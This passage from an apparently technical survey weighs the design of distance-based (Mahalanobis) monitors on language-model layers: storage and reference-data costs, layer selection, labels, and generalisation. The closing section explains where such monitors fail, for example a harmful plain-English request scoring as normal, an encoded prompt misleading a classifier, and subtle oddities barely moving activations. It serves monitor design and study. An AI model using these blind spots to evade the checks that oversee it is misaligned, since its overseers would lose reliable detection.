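Mahalanobis distance needs a covariance matrix for every monitored layer. For the 12 layers of BERT-base, that is 12 × 768 × 768, or about 7 million numbers, which take up 28 megabytes at four bytes each. A model with 32 layers of width 4,096, such as Llama 3.1 8B, needs 32 × 4,096 × 4,096, or about 537 million numbers, which take up 2.1 gigabytes. Each matrix is symmetric, so storing only half of it would nearly halve these amounts. Even without that saving, the memory is modest compared with what the 8 billion parameters of the Llama model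 take up.

The amount of reference data is a bigger obstacle. If the vectors are Gaussian and there are 15,000 reference texts, the average squared distance is about 5 percent larger for new normal texts than for the reference texts in BERT-base, and 38 percent larger in a model with a width of 4,096. Getting the wider model down to 5 percent would take about 80,000 reference texts. Treating each token as a separate data point provides far more vectors, but tokens from the same text aren't independent.

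Computing time is less of a concern. Vazhentsev and colleagues' detector, combined with the answer's probability, added between 5 and 8 percent to the time the model took to answer. Methods that generate several answers and compare them added at least 315 percent.

A designer can reduce all these requirements by compressing the vectors first. *TrajGuard* (2026) reduces each vector to a smaller set of directions, then computes distances at eight selected layers. Mallen's detector is smaller still: for 32 layers of width 4,096, it needs about 131,000 probe weights and a covariance matrix with 1,024 entries. But compression can discard the directions in which unusual inputs stand out, and the experiments on images showed that these may be the ones with the lowest variance.

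Some operators can't read a model's layers, because many models are available only through an interface that returns text. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) avoids internal vectors for this reason. Operators can still pass the text through a separate open model, as AdaptiveGuard does.

### The choices a designer faces

The table compares four detectors by the decisions behind them.

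| Detector | Layers | Model | Vector | Labels | Unusual examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDF | all | frozen or adapted | mean of tokens | none | none, or public text as a stand-in |
| Distance between probe outputs (quirky models) | all | the fine-tuned model itself | last token of the prompt, in some versions | correct answers to easy questions | none |
| Token distances with regression | all | the model that gives the answers | every token | quality of past answers | poor answers |
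| AdaptiveGuard | second-to-last | fine-tuned | mean of tokens | safe or unsafe | jailbreak prompts |

A few widely spaced layers are a sensible start. Darrin and colleagues gained only two points over the last layer alone by combining all the layers with an isolation forest. In *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), a fixed random set of layers matched or beat a carefully selected set on precision and recall in finding where false passages begin. A designer could record the distances at every layer during a trial and then drop the layers that don't improve detection.

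If only one layer can be monitored, the rule for choosing it matters. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared seven rules on five sets of questions, using a classifier trained on labelled answers. With Mistral 7B, the average AUROC ranged from 73.9 to 85.3 depending on the rule. The best rule estimates each layer's intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent directions its vectors occupy, and picks the layer at the first clear peak. This rule needs no labels, so ordinary data may be more useful for choosing a layer than premise 4 assumes. Nobody has yet shown that the rule also works for distances from normal text.

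The choice between a frozen and a fine-tuned model depends largely on what the monitor is for. Uppaal and colleagues needed only one layer of a frozen model to detect text from another domain, while fine-tuning helped detect new classes in the same domain. A monitor for odd behaviour has to use the layers of the deployed model, however that model was trained. Each update changes those layers, so the operator has to recompute the means and covariances.

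Some choices of vector that work for BERT don't work for a decoder, where each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. A special token at the start, like [CLS], would have the same vector for every text, so designers normally use the last token, whose vector can depend on the whole text. However, Wang and colleagues found that Llama often kept writing after it had answered, sometimes repeating or contradicting itself, and that the last token of the first sentence gave better results than the final token.

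Labels help a lot in detecting false answers. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, measured each answer's distance to the average vector of correct answers and to that of incorrect ones, and found that this worked about as well as a trained probe. The probes had AUROCs of 80 to 97 at the best layer of each of 11 models, while features that didn't use labels reached only 51 to 62. Even a small number of labels helps. With GPT-2, 25 labelled examples gave an AUROC of 69, and 100 examples gave 76.

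Training a detector on examples of unusual inputs helps it detect inputs of the same kind, but may not help with other kinds. Vazhentsev's group trained one version of their regression on every task except the one they tested it on. Its score on TruthfulQA fell from 0.353 to 0.122, below the 0.277 from using the answer's probability alone. On MMLU it fell from 0.816 to 0.681, still well above the score from probability alone. A cautious designer would keep a detector fitted only to normal data alongside any detector trained on known problems.

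### When unusual doesn't mean harmful

The main objection to all these monitors is that how unusual an input is doesn't reliably show whether it is harmful. In AdaptiveGuard's test data, 640 of the 954 prompts that count as normal are unsafe. A dangerous request in plain English is supposed to have a small distance, and the system relies on its separate safe-or-unsafe classifier to stop it. A customer's harmless prompt may be far from both class means if it contains program code or is in a language missing from the reference data. AdaptiveGuard also retrains on the prompts it flags. In the experiments these were all real jailbreaks, but in service they could include harmless prompts, which the system might then learn to block.

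Better distance measures can't answer this objection, because the reference data define what is normal and contain no information about harm. Monitoring more layers also wouldn't help detect oddities that barely change the vectors, such as those involving prosecutors and sheriffs in Li's sentence pairs.

A distance monitor can still help choose which requests to send to a person or a slower, more accurate check. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are real problems, and a detector flags 60 of them along with 5 percent of the rest. About 1.2 percent of the flagged requests are then problems, compared with 0.1 percent of all requests, so a reviewer finds them 12 times as often as by checking at random. That is precise enough for choosing what to review, but not for blocking requests automatically.

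A large distance can also indicate that an input is unlike the data another safety system was trained on. For example, a classifier trained on English prompts may mislabel an encoded prompt with high confidence, and a large distance is a reason to distrust that label.

Averaging distances over many inputs can reveal shifts too small to detect in a single input. In the earlier example, a shift in one of BERT's 768 numbers raised the squared distance by only 9, while the standard deviation was 39. If the same shift affects 1,000 independent texts, their average squared distance has a standard error of 1.2, so a rise of 9 is easy to detect. An operator who tracks the average at each layer from week to week could therefore notice a change in the users, or in the model after an update, even when no single request looks strange.
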